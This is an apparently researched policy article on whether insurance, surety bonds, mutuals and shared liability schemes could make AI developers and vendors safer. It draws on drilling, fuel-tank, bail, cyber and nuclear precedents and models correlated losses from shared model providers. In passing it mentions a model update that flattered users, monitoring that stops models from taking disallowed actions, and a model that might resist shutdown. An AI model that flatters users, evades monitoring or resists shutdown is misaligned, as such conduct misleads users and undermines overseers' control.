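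The test helps organize the evidence, but Trout doesn't try to measure either effect. He shows that insurers could make AI companies safer, but not that they would succeed. He doesn't expect this to happen by default, so he proposes a carefully designed insurance mandate.

Sureties do worse on the same test. If the managers of the $5 billion company underestimate the danger, a surety has little reason to correct them, because it expects the company to repay the full $1 billion either way.

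## Whether insurance and bonds have reduced harm in other industries

The best tests of whether insurance or bonds prevent harm come from places where a law changed who had to hold them, because researchers can compare the companies that had to comply with similar companies that didn't. Texas provides such a test for bonds and Michigan for insurance.

### Drilling bonds in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement to protect the groundwater, which costs thousands of dollars. If the owner goes out of business first, it leaves an "orphan well" for the state to plug. During the 1990s, Texas producers with clean records could pay a $100 annual fee instead of posting financial security, and most producers did so. A 2001 law ended that option, and from March 2002 each producer had to provide security when it next renewed its annual license.

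*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the rule substantially improved small firms' environmental results and reduced their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

Producers mostly met the Texas rule with bonds, although Boomhower calls it an insurance requirement and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) describes it as a duty to buy private insurance. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower 2015), an earlier version of the research, reports that 97% of the license renewals backed by security from 2002 to 2005 used surety bonds or bank letters of credit, and the rest used cash. The Texas results are therefore evidence about bonds, although the 97% figure doesn't separate surety bonds from letters of credit.

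A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. A safe, solvent firm typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond amount a year, while a firm with weak finances or a bad record could pay more than 15% and have to post collateral. The bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

The state had assigned each firm a renewal month long before the law passed, so in any month of the first year, some firms needed a bond and otherwise similar firms didn't yet. The figures below come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, where years run from March to February.

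| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 16.5% in 2001, 28.3% in 2002 |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry | 7.0% in 2001, 7.1% in 2002 |
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25%, or 33% among the smallest 80% of firms |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% after a comparison with Louisiana |

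The evidence is strongest for departures, which jumped when the rule took effect, mainly among small firms, and fell back a year later. The firms that left had 42% more violations per well than those that stayed, according to the 2015 version. The firms that stayed also seem to have become more careful, since their violation rate fell by 16%, compared with 19% for all firms.

The fall in orphan wells is also convincing, because plugging wells was the main purpose of the bonds. Departing firms orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterward.

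The bonds probably explain less of the fall in blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well. A bad blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a surety with $25,000 at stake had little reason to worry about the full cost. Blowouts also began to fall around June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, before firms needed bonds. Boomhower says firms may have improved early to get cheaper bonds, and finds no other Texas rule change that would explain the drop. The comparison with Louisiana makes a national cause less likely, but doesn't rule out another cause specific to Texas.

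Sureties had an easier job in Texas than they would with an AI vendor, because nobody can estimate the cost of an AI agent's next mistake from a physical measurement. In Texas, sureties could estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth, at about $2 a foot, and compare the total with the firm's revenue. The state also kept detailed records of violations. Among firms that left, 22% faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with under 10% of those that stayed.

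The Texas bonds were also small. Boomhower argues that they were so far below the worst possible damage that collateral costs probably didn't exclude many responsible firms. Other operators acquired 88% of the leases of firms that left in 2002. A $1 billion bond for an AI company could exclude far more useful activity.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to cover the cleanup costs. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 per tank a year, no matter how likely the tank was to leak. Fuel taxes covered most of the remaining costs.

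By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared the three states' leaks before and after the switch, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

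| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules phased out the worst tanks. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by about 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities. Over eight years, that difference came to more than 3,000 avoided leaks, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

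The estimate depends on how the two states are compared. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. By that measure, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a large improvement.

Insurance premiums gave owners a clear financial reason to replace old tanks. At the insurer Zurich's 2004 rates, covering a new double-walled tank cost as little as $185 a year, while covering a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. Yin and colleagues calculate that an owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier, while spending the money a year sooner would cost about $2,700. Under a state fund, the owner would bear the same cost but save nothing on premiums.

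About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the study. These stations cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois barely changed theirs. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Stations closed at similar rates in the two states, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more likely to leak.

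Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, which would make private insurance look better than it was. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. They also wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) provides some support. According to Boomhower, it found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, although its statewide totals couldn't show how individual owners responded.

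Michigan's tank owners had coverage both before and after 1995, but the price changed from a flat fee to a premium based on risk. The results therefore don't show that insurance makes companies more careful than they would be without it, which is the standard Schwarcz and Abraham set for the regulation thesis. For AI, the results suggest that a government fund charging every company the same price would be a mistake, but they don't show whether insured AI companies would be safer than uninsured ones.

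### Defendants released on bail

A commercial bail bond is a surety bond in which the defendant is the principal, the court is the obligee, and the bond dealer promises to pay the bail if the defendant doesn't appear for trial. If the defendant disappears, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to find them before losing the money.

*The Fugitive* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2004) compared defendants released on commercial bonds with those released in other ways, such as on a promise to return or a deposit paid to the court. It used data on 36,231 felony defendants released between 1988 and 1996, according to an account by Tabarrok reposted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity. About a quarter of released felony defendants failed to appear, and about 30% of those were still missing a year later.

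Defendants released on commercial bonds consistently missed court less often than other released defendants, although critics had argued that commercial bail gives defendants no reason to return because the dealer keeps the fee either way. Helland and Tabarrok attribute part of this gap to differences between the defendants. For example, people charged with minor crimes may be more likely to be released on a promise to return, and may expect the police not to look for them. The study therefore matched defendants who had similar chances of getting each kind of release, but matching can't fully correct for things a judge noticed that aren't in the data.

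Helland and Tabarrok also credit the dealers' own efforts. A defendant who runs owes the dealer the full bond but often can't pay, so dealers ask for collateral and get relatives to sign as well. A defendant who isn't afraid of the law may still appear in court because his mother could lose her house if he runs. Dealers also remind defendants of court dates and sometimes require them to check in.

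An AI surety could use monitoring and cosigners as bail bond dealers do, but it wouldn't have the dealers' legal powers. Their agents can break into a defendant's home without a warrant and bring the defendant back across state lines. It is also much easier to establish that a defendant missed a court date than that an AI agent was badly supervised.

Bail bond dealers have less reason to monitor defendants if courts don't collect the bonds. The Texas Public Policy Foundation cites a 2025 estimate by the chairman of Harris County's bail board that forfeitures happen only about 1% of the time. Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against the bail industry, reports in *All profit, no risk* that local governments are owed thousands or even millions of dollars on forfeited bonds. A government that requires bonds from AI companies would have to be willing to claim on them.

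The results also depend on the alternative to the bond. Research in New York City found that defendants on commercial bonds missed court no less often than those who paid cash bail, although the bonds slightly improved the chance that someone who missed a court date would return within 30 days. This makes sense because people who pay cash get most or all of it back by appearing, so they already have their own money at stake, like the AI company that can afford to pay for its own accidents.

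### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents, and its record, as Schwarcz and Wolff describe it, is less encouraging.

Many insurers required encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm a login in a second way, such as with a code on their phone. They mostly checked for these safeguards with long questionnaires, which often failed to establish how a company had set them up. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had left some important accounts without it.

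Bad answers also make it harder to learn which safeguards work. Suppose attackers break into 10% of companies without a safeguard each year but only 4% of those that have it set up properly, a 60% cut in risk. If 500 customers say they have the safeguard but 200 of them have set it up so badly that it doesn't help, the insurer will see break-ins at 6.4% of the 500. The safeguard will appear to cut the risk by only 36%, and the insurer will offer too small a discount for it.

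Insurers' data was also incomplete, because American companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but not ransomware or other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. The data also became outdated as attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced an unexpected surge in ransomware claims, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

The lawyers discouraged investigators from recording a company's safeguards because they worried that the findings would help people suing it. This could reduce the cost of one claim, but it also left out information that might have prevented later ones.

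Competition kept the checks weak, as Trout and colleagues fear it will in AI insurance. Brokers and clients pressed for quick, undemanding assessments, and many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers.

Schwarcz and Wolff's account doesn't include a comparison like the one between Michigan and Illinois, so it can't establish how many attacks companies would have suffered without insurance. Some of the safeguards may have prevented attacks, but the insurers' poor records make it hard to know how many did.

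Cyber insurance is an inexact comparison for AI, because many AI losses involve no attacker. Insurers might learn more quickly about ordinary mistakes than about attacks, if customers report them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that governments should act early to require AI companies to report incidents, because American regulators left data collection to cyber insurers for about two decades and the insurers never managed to do it.

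### Inspections of nuclear plants

Nuclear insurers rely much less on questionnaires. They send engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. Trout and colleagues report premium differences of up to about 40%, which give operators a financial reason to fix problems early.

It is much harder to say how many accidents the insurers have prevented, because others also oversee the plants. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the plants and can order one to shut down. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reviews each plant using teams that include staff from other plants. Operators have good reason to take these reviews seriously, since under the Price-Anderson Act a severe accident at one plant can cost all of them money.

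The same plants have had all three kinds of inspection for decades, so a good safety record can't be credited to any one of them. A regulator's order to shut down may also matter more to an operator than a 40% difference in premiums, because a closed plant earns nothing. The nuclear case shows that insurers can do detailed technical inspections alongside a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence that they could replace one.

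### What the more successful cases have in common

Insurance and bonds seem to work best when the insurer or surety can observe the precautions, sees losses often enough to learn from them, and will lose money if it misjudges the risk.

| Case | What the insurer or surety could observe | Frequency of losses | Its own money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas drilling | Well depth, revenue and past violations | About 16 orphan wells a month before the rule | Up to the size of the bond, if the producer couldn't repay it |
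| Michigan fuel tanks | The tank's age, material and past leaks | Over six leaks per 100 facilities a year before the switch | Cleanup costs and damages, up to the limit |
| Commercial bail | Whether the defendant checked in and appeared | About a quarter of released felony defendants missed court | The bond, if the court collected it |
| Cyber insurance | Mostly answers to questionnaires | Frequent, but often unreported | Claims, up to the limit |
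| Nuclear plants | The plant itself | Severe accidents are very rare | Claims, up to the limit |

Cyber insurance shows that insurers need more than a financial stake to reduce harm. Cyber insurers lost heavily on ransomware claims, so they had good reason to want safer customers, but they often couldn't tell which customers were safe or what would make the others safer.

The refund agent's ordinary mistakes have more in common with leaking fuel tanks. An insurer with access to the vendor's logs could check whether a clerk approves large refunds and whether the answer filter is on. With enough similar customers, it could also learn fairly quickly whether those precautions reduce losses. The main difference is that an update can make a safe agent unsafe overnight, while a steel tank corrodes over many years.

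Fraud against the same agent is closer to the cyber case, because attackers will look for ways around the safeguards the insurer requires. Even if they succeeded, a cap on the agent's payments would limit the loss.

Catastrophes caused by the most capable models would be as rare as severe nuclear accidents, or rarer, and insurers lack comparable engineering knowledge to guide their inspections. Insurers could still learn from smaller failures. Nuclear operators count unplanned reactor shutdowns, which happen much more often than accidents. An insurer could count how often a developer's monitoring stops a model from taking an action it isn't allowed to take. A rising count might mean the model is getting more dangerous or the monitoring is getting better, so the insurer would need enough access to tell which.

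## Measuring losses that strike many policyholders at once

An insurer that covers a thousand shops against fire can predict fairly well how many will burn, even though it can't know which ones. This is diversification, and it works only if policyholders' losses are largely independent. Leung and colleagues list independent losses among six conditions that make a risk insurable. They conclude that reliance on a few AI models is the clearest new problem AI creates for insurers, because a fault in one model can cause losses at hundreds of careful companies in the same week.

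### A portfolio of 1,000 policies

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a $5 million limit. Each policy has a 2% chance every year of a full-limit loss and no chance of a smaller one. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the losses are independent, the annual number of claims has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. At the 99.5% confidence level used in European capital rules, the insurer would have no more than 32 claims in a year and pay no more than $160 million.

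Now suppose that 400 of the policyholders use models from the same provider. Each year there is a 1% chance that a failure at that provider causes a full loss at all 400.

| | Independent losses | With the provider failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | $100 million | About $120 million |
| Most the insurer pays in 99.5% of years | $160 million | About $2 billion |

The failure raises expected losses by only a fifth because it is rare. But it happens in one year out of 100, so the worst 0.5% of years are all failure years. In a typical failure year, the insurer receives the 400 claims caused by the failure and about 12 more from its other customers.

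Selling more policies doesn't diversify away the risk from a shared provider. With 10,000 policies and independent losses, the 99.5% figure would fall from 1.6 times expected losses to about 1.2 times. But if 40% of the customers still shared a provider, it would stay at about 17 times expected losses however many policies the insurer sold.

The insurer therefore needs about $1.9 billion more capital. If capital costs 10% a year, that adds $190,000 to the cost of each policy, which is more than the $120,000 the insurer expects to pay in claims. A large insurer could reduce this added cost by using the same capital to also back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes.

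The 99.5% figure can also understate the risk. If the yearly chance of the provider failure were 0.4% instead of 1%, the figure would be only about $175 million, although the insurer would still owe $2 billion if the failure happened. The average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, about $1.7 billion, would reflect the risk much better.

Assuming 400 full losses is harsh, since a provider's customers use its models for different things. But even if only 100 customers claimed, the 99.5% figure would be about $590 million.

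### Six sources of accumulated losses

RAND counts five mechanisms by which AI could cause accumulated losses across different kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues, whose co-authors include RAND's Sasha Romanosky, describe six sources:

| Source | How the losses would spread | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Court rulings and new laws | Many companies become liable for the same thing at once | Unexpected legal changes helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
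| Cloud companies | An outage at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together provide about 60% of cloud services, stops many agents | Cyber insurers have modeled such outages for years |
| Shared applications and tools | A bug reaches every customer of one product | Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data |
| Model providers | A faulty model affects every product built on it | OpenAI reversed a 2025 update to GPT-4o after a week because the model flattered its users too much |
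| Weaknesses common to all models | One attack works on many agents, or spreads between them | Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss |
| Interactions between agents | Agents react to one another and amplify a mistake, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes | Small incidents, with no catastrophic losses |

An insurer that tracked only its policyholders' model providers would miss some losses that strike many policyholders at once. For example, if an appeals court held companies strictly liable for whatever their AI agents promise, retailers would face more claims no matter whose model they used.

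Shared hiring software shows how one product can repeat the same decision at many companies. Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?* describes a study that found 42 algorithms in use at more than one employer, so applicants rejected by one employer were likely to be rejected by others using the same algorithm. One position in 20 showed an adverse effect on Asian applicants. If a court found one of these algorithms discriminatory, every employer using it could face claims.

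A model can also become unavailable without a technical fault. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a report from the risk modeling firm CyberCube, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, and the US government forced its withdrawal three days later. It returned on 1 July with new safeguards.

Losses from the withdrawal of a model depend on how easily each customer can manage without it. The insurer Allianz Commercial calls these AI-dependency losses, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). A retailer that still has staff to answer customers might lose very little, while one that has dismissed them could lose a week's sales.

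### How much depends on three providers

Trout and colleagues name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three providers behind over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same figure as the three companies' share of the enterprise market for access to models, so it describes the market rather than any insurer's customers. For example, an insurer that specializes in customer service agents might find that one provider serves 60% of its policyholders.

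According to the paper, a provider's failure might cause fewer losses than its market share suggests, because each provider offers several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

Backups should work well against outages, because the vendor's software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to another. They would help much less with the refund error, because the agent kept answering customers promptly all weekend and nothing would have triggered the switch.

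The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) described an AI vendor as a single point of failure for all its customers. But according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Guy Carpenter's analysts have also argued that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modelers, although it will probably make cyberattacks more frequent and severe. Their argument is plausible for outages, since businesses already depended on a few cloud companies before they used AI agents. It is less reassuring about wrong answers, which aren't captured in cyber models because they involve no attack or outage.

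In Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon says that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes a thousand losses at once.

### From a list of models to a limit on losses

To measure its exposure, an insurer has to record which provider and model version each policyholder uses, what the agent is allowed to do, and whether there is a backup. This information is hard to collect. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, but can't easily determine what the company uses it for. Asking the company may not help, since a retailer that bought its agent from a vendor may not know which model the agent runs on. The insurer might then have to ask the vendor.

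The list should also include policies that don't mention AI. IT-Online reports that insurers may record AI losses as cyber, directors' liability, product liability or crime claims. An insurer that counted only its AI policies could find 400 customers of one provider and miss hundreds more of that provider's customers who have general liability cover.

The underwriter then writes scenarios specific enough to estimate the losses from each. For example, a provider might release an update on a Friday that makes AI customer service agents invent refund terms, and withdraw it on Monday. Of the 400 policyholders that use the provider, 250 have agents that talk to customers, and 150 of those receive updates automatically. The underwriter thinks 100 of the 150 would have a claim, averaging $1 million each, or $100 million in total.

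If nobody noticed the fault for three weeks, each company's loss could be seven times as large. But each company's policy would pay only its $5 million limit, so the total would be $500 million. The insurer should keep both estimates alongside the $2 billion it would owe if all 400 policies paid in full. The $2 billion comes from the contracts, while the smaller figures depend on the underwriter's guesses about who would claim.

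The insurer then has to decide how much of this it can afford. It has several ways to reduce the $2 billion:

- **A sublimit.** If each policy paid at most $500,000 for failures that begin with a model provider, the 400 policies would cost no more than $200 million.
- **A cap on customers per provider.** A cap of 100 policies would limit the loss to $500 million. But if three providers served 80% of applicants in equal shares, the insurer would reach all three caps after selling about 375 policies.
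- **An exclusion.** Trout and colleagues consider excluding failures of upstream models the most workable approach for now. It would protect the insurer, but leave the retailer without cover for a refund error that began with the model.
- **Reinsurance.** A reinsurer might agree to pay up to $800 million of any one event, after the insurer has paid the first $200 million. In the $500 million scenario, the insurer would recover $300 million. If all 400 policies paid in full, it would recover $800 million and still have to find $1.2 billion.

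Reinsurance doesn't remove the problem, because other insurers' customers use the same models. A reinsurer that sold this contract to ten similar insurers could owe $8 billion for one faulty update.

### When 400 claims count as one loss

The reinsurance pays for "any one event", so the insurer's recovery depends on what counts as an event. If the 400 full claims are one event, the insurer recovers $800 million. If they are 400 separate events of $5 million each, none reaches $200 million and the insurer recovers nothing. The reinsurer could argue that the events were separate because each company had configured its own agent and failed to check the agent's work.

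Whether related claims count as one loss or several also matters within a single policy. Suppose the vendor's refund agent misleads customers of 20 retailers, and each retailer claims $1 million from the vendor. The vendor's policy has a $2 million limit and a $50,000 deductible for each loss, with no limit on the yearly total. If an aggregation clause combines the claims into one loss, the insurer pays $2 million. If the claims count as 20 separate losses, it pays $950,000 for each, or $19 million in total.

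An aggregation clause defines when related claims count as one loss, often when they came from the same event, the same cause or a series of related acts. The wording can greatly affect how much the insurer pays. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two.

To decide whether losses count as one event, courts often look at whether they happened close together in time and place. Reinsurance contracts for storms commonly treat all the damage within 72 hours as one event. This approach works badly for AI, because the same fault could mislead customers in 30 countries, and some companies might install the faulty version weeks after others.

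The contract could instead define an event by the defect that caused the losses. It might count all losses from the same defect in the same model version, between the version's release and its withdrawal, as one event. The insurer would want matching words in its policies and its reinsurance, so that it didn't pay policyholders for 20 losses and recover from its reinsurer for only one. It would also need logs to show that the same defect had affected all 400 companies, rather than similar mistakes with different causes.

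### Scenarios published in 2025 and 2026

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, published a list of AI loss scenarios ranging from a chatbot's harmful advice to a satellite collision. It had used the list for a 2025 survey that drew 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters.

Most of the survey's scenarios are about a loss under one policy. The original list had two scenarios in which many liability or property losses happened together, but the published version marks both as removed. The survey is therefore of little help in estimating how many policyholders would claim at once.

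The Lloyd's Market Association's summary of survey responses suggests that individual claims could be large. In 58% of responses about wrong professional advice, respondents said such a loss might reach the full policy limit. However, no scenario received more than 19 responses, and respondents had little claims data to go on.

Laux and colleagues are more concerned with accumulation. They sort AI events into six families, including wrong output, bad automated decisions, physical accidents and failures in the AI supply chain. They consider supply chain failures among the most systemic, because a single failure could affect every user of a model. Insurers can use the report's grid to mark which of their policies would cover each family. This would help them find exposures they had overlooked, but the report gives no probabilities or loss estimates.

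The broker Gallagher Re published a white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo in March 2026 (Mixides, 2026). According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the paper argues that AI failures lack the geographic and time limits of natural catastrophes. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in Ohio as well as Florida, but shops in both states may use the same AI model, so one failure could cause losses in both.

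In July, Trout and colleagues were still urging modeling firms to start building formal AI catastrophe scenarios. For each scenario, they want the firms to define the event, explain how losses would spread, and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have already done this for cyber catastrophes.

Regulators and market bodies could collect the data for such estimates. Lloyd's already requires the syndicates that sell insurance in its market to report their combined cyber exposures. It could ask for the same totals by AI provider, which would show whether many insurers were exposed to the same one.

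Past claims are a poor guide to the size of these losses. According to IT-Online, Allianz expects that the AI cases it is tracking, including vehicle accidents and shareholder lawsuits, could cost insurers about $100 million in total. That is about what the 1,000-policy insurer would pay in an average year, and only a twentieth of what it would pay for the provider failure.

### Bonds for companies that share a model

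A surety has the same problem if the companies it guarantees depend on one provider. Suppose it has issued a $1 million bond to each of 400 vendors whose AI agents are all built on the same model. Each vendor has promised to repay its customers for its agent's errors. Annual premiums of 1% of the penal sum bring in $4 million.

In an ordinary year, four vendors fail to pay and the surety recovers 70% of what it pays for them, so it loses $1.2 million. Then the provider releases a faulty update, and 200 vendors can't pay their customers. The surety would lose $60 million if it still recovered 70%, but $160 million, or 40 years of premiums, if it recovered only 20%.

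The surety recovers less from the vendors because the fault also reduces the value of the assets behind their promises to repay. A vendor's main assets may be its software and its contracts with customers, who are leaving. Rivals that might normally buy a failed vendor's business face the same problem. A parent company that signed the indemnity agreement may also sell products built on the same model.

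Screening each vendor separately wouldn't reveal this, because all 400 could have good accounts, experienced managers and clean test results the day before the update. The surety would have to record which model each principal uses, as an insurer does, and find out whether the people and companies that signed the indemnity agreements also depend on that model.

The surety could then limit the total penal sum of its bonds for vendors that rely on any one provider. A cap of $20 million would allow only 20 of these bonds, but if all 20 vendors defaulted and the surety recovered nothing, its loss would still equal five years of premiums from all 400 bonds. Collateral whose value doesn't depend on AI, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, would also help. The surety would need to get it before the provider failed, since 200 struggling vendors couldn't provide it afterward.

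The surety might instead insist that the vendors' promises exclude errors caused by the underlying model. The vendors would then owe nothing for the faulty update, so the surety would owe nothing either. Each retailer would still have a $1 million bond, but the bond wouldn't cover the failure most likely to bankrupt its vendor.

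## Covering losses too large for one insurer or surety

Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance that an AI system causes $1 trillion of harm from 2% to 1%, saving society an expected $10 billion a year. An insurer whose policy has a $1 billion limit would save only an expected $10 million a year, so it has no reason to offer the developer a bigger discount than that. A surety with a $1 billion bond would save at most the same amount. If the precaution cost $100 million a year, society would gain far more than that, but neither firm would give the developer enough reason to take it.

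More money at stake would help only in proportion:

| Money at stake | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| $1 billion policy or bond | $10 million |
| $16.3 billion, the most America's nuclear accident fund would pay | $163 million |
| $20 billion, roughly what private insurers could withstand | $200 million |
| $131 billion, Anthropic's cash | $1.3 billion |
| $1 trillion, the whole harm | $10 billion |

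The $20 billion figure is a rough reading of Trout and colleagues' estimate that insurers could survive losses in the low tens of billions. Anthropic similarly warned investors in its October 2026 securities filing, quoted by National Law Review, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a measurement of insurers' capacity, but it is probably right.

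The cash figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Victims might not collect all of it, because Anthropic has also committed about $800 billion to computing, and its suppliers could have claims. The shareholders have more to lose, since CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company is expected to be worth over $1 trillion. If a disaster wiped that out, their loss would be as large as the harm, so in theory they already have enough reason to take the precaution.

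A developer can't compensate victims with shares that have become worthless, and the harm could be much larger than the shares were worth. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual probability of a loss that size by one percentage point would be worth $160 billion a year.

Weil accepts that premiums stop reflecting risk accurately once potential losses exceed what insurers can pay, because beyond that point insurers are judgment-proof too. He argues that insurance still helps, since many precautions against insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring agents, also make catastrophes less likely. If the $100 million precaution also cut ordinary claims by $120 million a year, the savings on an accurately priced premium would cover its cost. The argument is much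 weaker for a precaution that matters only in extreme cases, such as delaying a model that might resist shutdown.

### Price-Anderson's layers

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance with a promise by reactor owners to pay for one another's accidents. The current amounts are in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025):

| Layer | Who pays | Most it pays |
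|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers covering the site of the accident | $500 million |
| Assessments after the accident | The owners of 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Harm above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage to the public, the insurers would pay $500 million and the reactor owners would share the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the money would take about two years. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defenses, which makes it easier for victims to claim compensation.

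The private layer is cheap and has been enough so far. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average site's premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the limit. The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million. No accident has reached the reactor owners' layer, so nobody knows how smoothly the assessments would work.

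The owner responsible for an accident pays the same assessment as every other owner. A precaution that cut the chance of a huge accident by one percentage point would save the owner of one reactor about $1.7 million a year in assessments, though it would also make the owner less likely to lose its plant. The other owners have a reason to press for safety because they would pay most of the cost of an accident.

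Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the owners don't pay for damage above it. The Fukushima disaster in Japan caused over $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service puts the limit for a similar three-reactor accident in America at $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims get money sooner and more reliably than they would from ordinary lawsuits.

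The cap would be a poor model for the richest AI developers. Anthropic's cash alone is eight times the nuclear fund. If a new law capped the company's liability at $16.3 billion, the precaution would save it at most $163 million a year instead of $1.3 billion. The assessments are more useful because they raise money from companies that didn't cause the accident. But there are 95 reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers, so each developer would have to promise billions.

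### A mutual owned by AI developers

Developers could voluntarily pool their money in a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that many of America's largest law firms insure themselves this way even though they compete for clients. Trout would like a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic losses only. He would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A pure captive brings in no outside money and gives nobody outside the company a reason to check the company's safety.

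Suppose five developers each pay $1 billion into a mutual and promise another $3 billion if needed. One of them then causes a $12 billion accident. The mutual spends its $5 billion and collects $1.4 billion more from each member, so each has paid $2.4 billion in total.

This weakens the responsible developer's own incentive to prevent the accident. A precaution that cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save the developer $120 million a year if it were uninsured but able to pay, but only $24 million in the mutual. The other four members would save $96 million between them, so they should be willing to hire good inspectors and charge careless members more. They also know more about AI than an ordinary insurer does.

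However, the mutual's members may not want rivals to see their unreleased models, and they could use safety rules to slow a competitor. They might also agree to be lenient with one another. The mutual would be poorly diversified, because an accident at one developer could scare away every member's customers just as the mutual asked members for more money.

### Making rivals pay the excess

Friedman proposes a stronger version of this arrangement, called shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its own riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from its AI revenue, the size of its models and the computing power they use. The proposal is based on the state funds that make American insurers cover the claims of a bankrupt competitor.

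Suppose a developer with $20 billion causes $200 billion of harm. It pays everything it has, and its four rivals owe the other $180 billion. If the formula gives them shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $72 billion, $54 billion, $36 billion and $18 billion.

Suppose a $500 million precaution would have cut the yearly chance of this accident by one percentage point. The developer would have saved only $200 million a year, so it wouldn't have taken the precaution. The rival with the largest share would have saved $720 million, so it could have paid the full $500 million and still gained. Friedman expects developers in this position to share safety tools, agree on audits and form mutuals. He suggests exempting genuine safety agreements from antitrust law.

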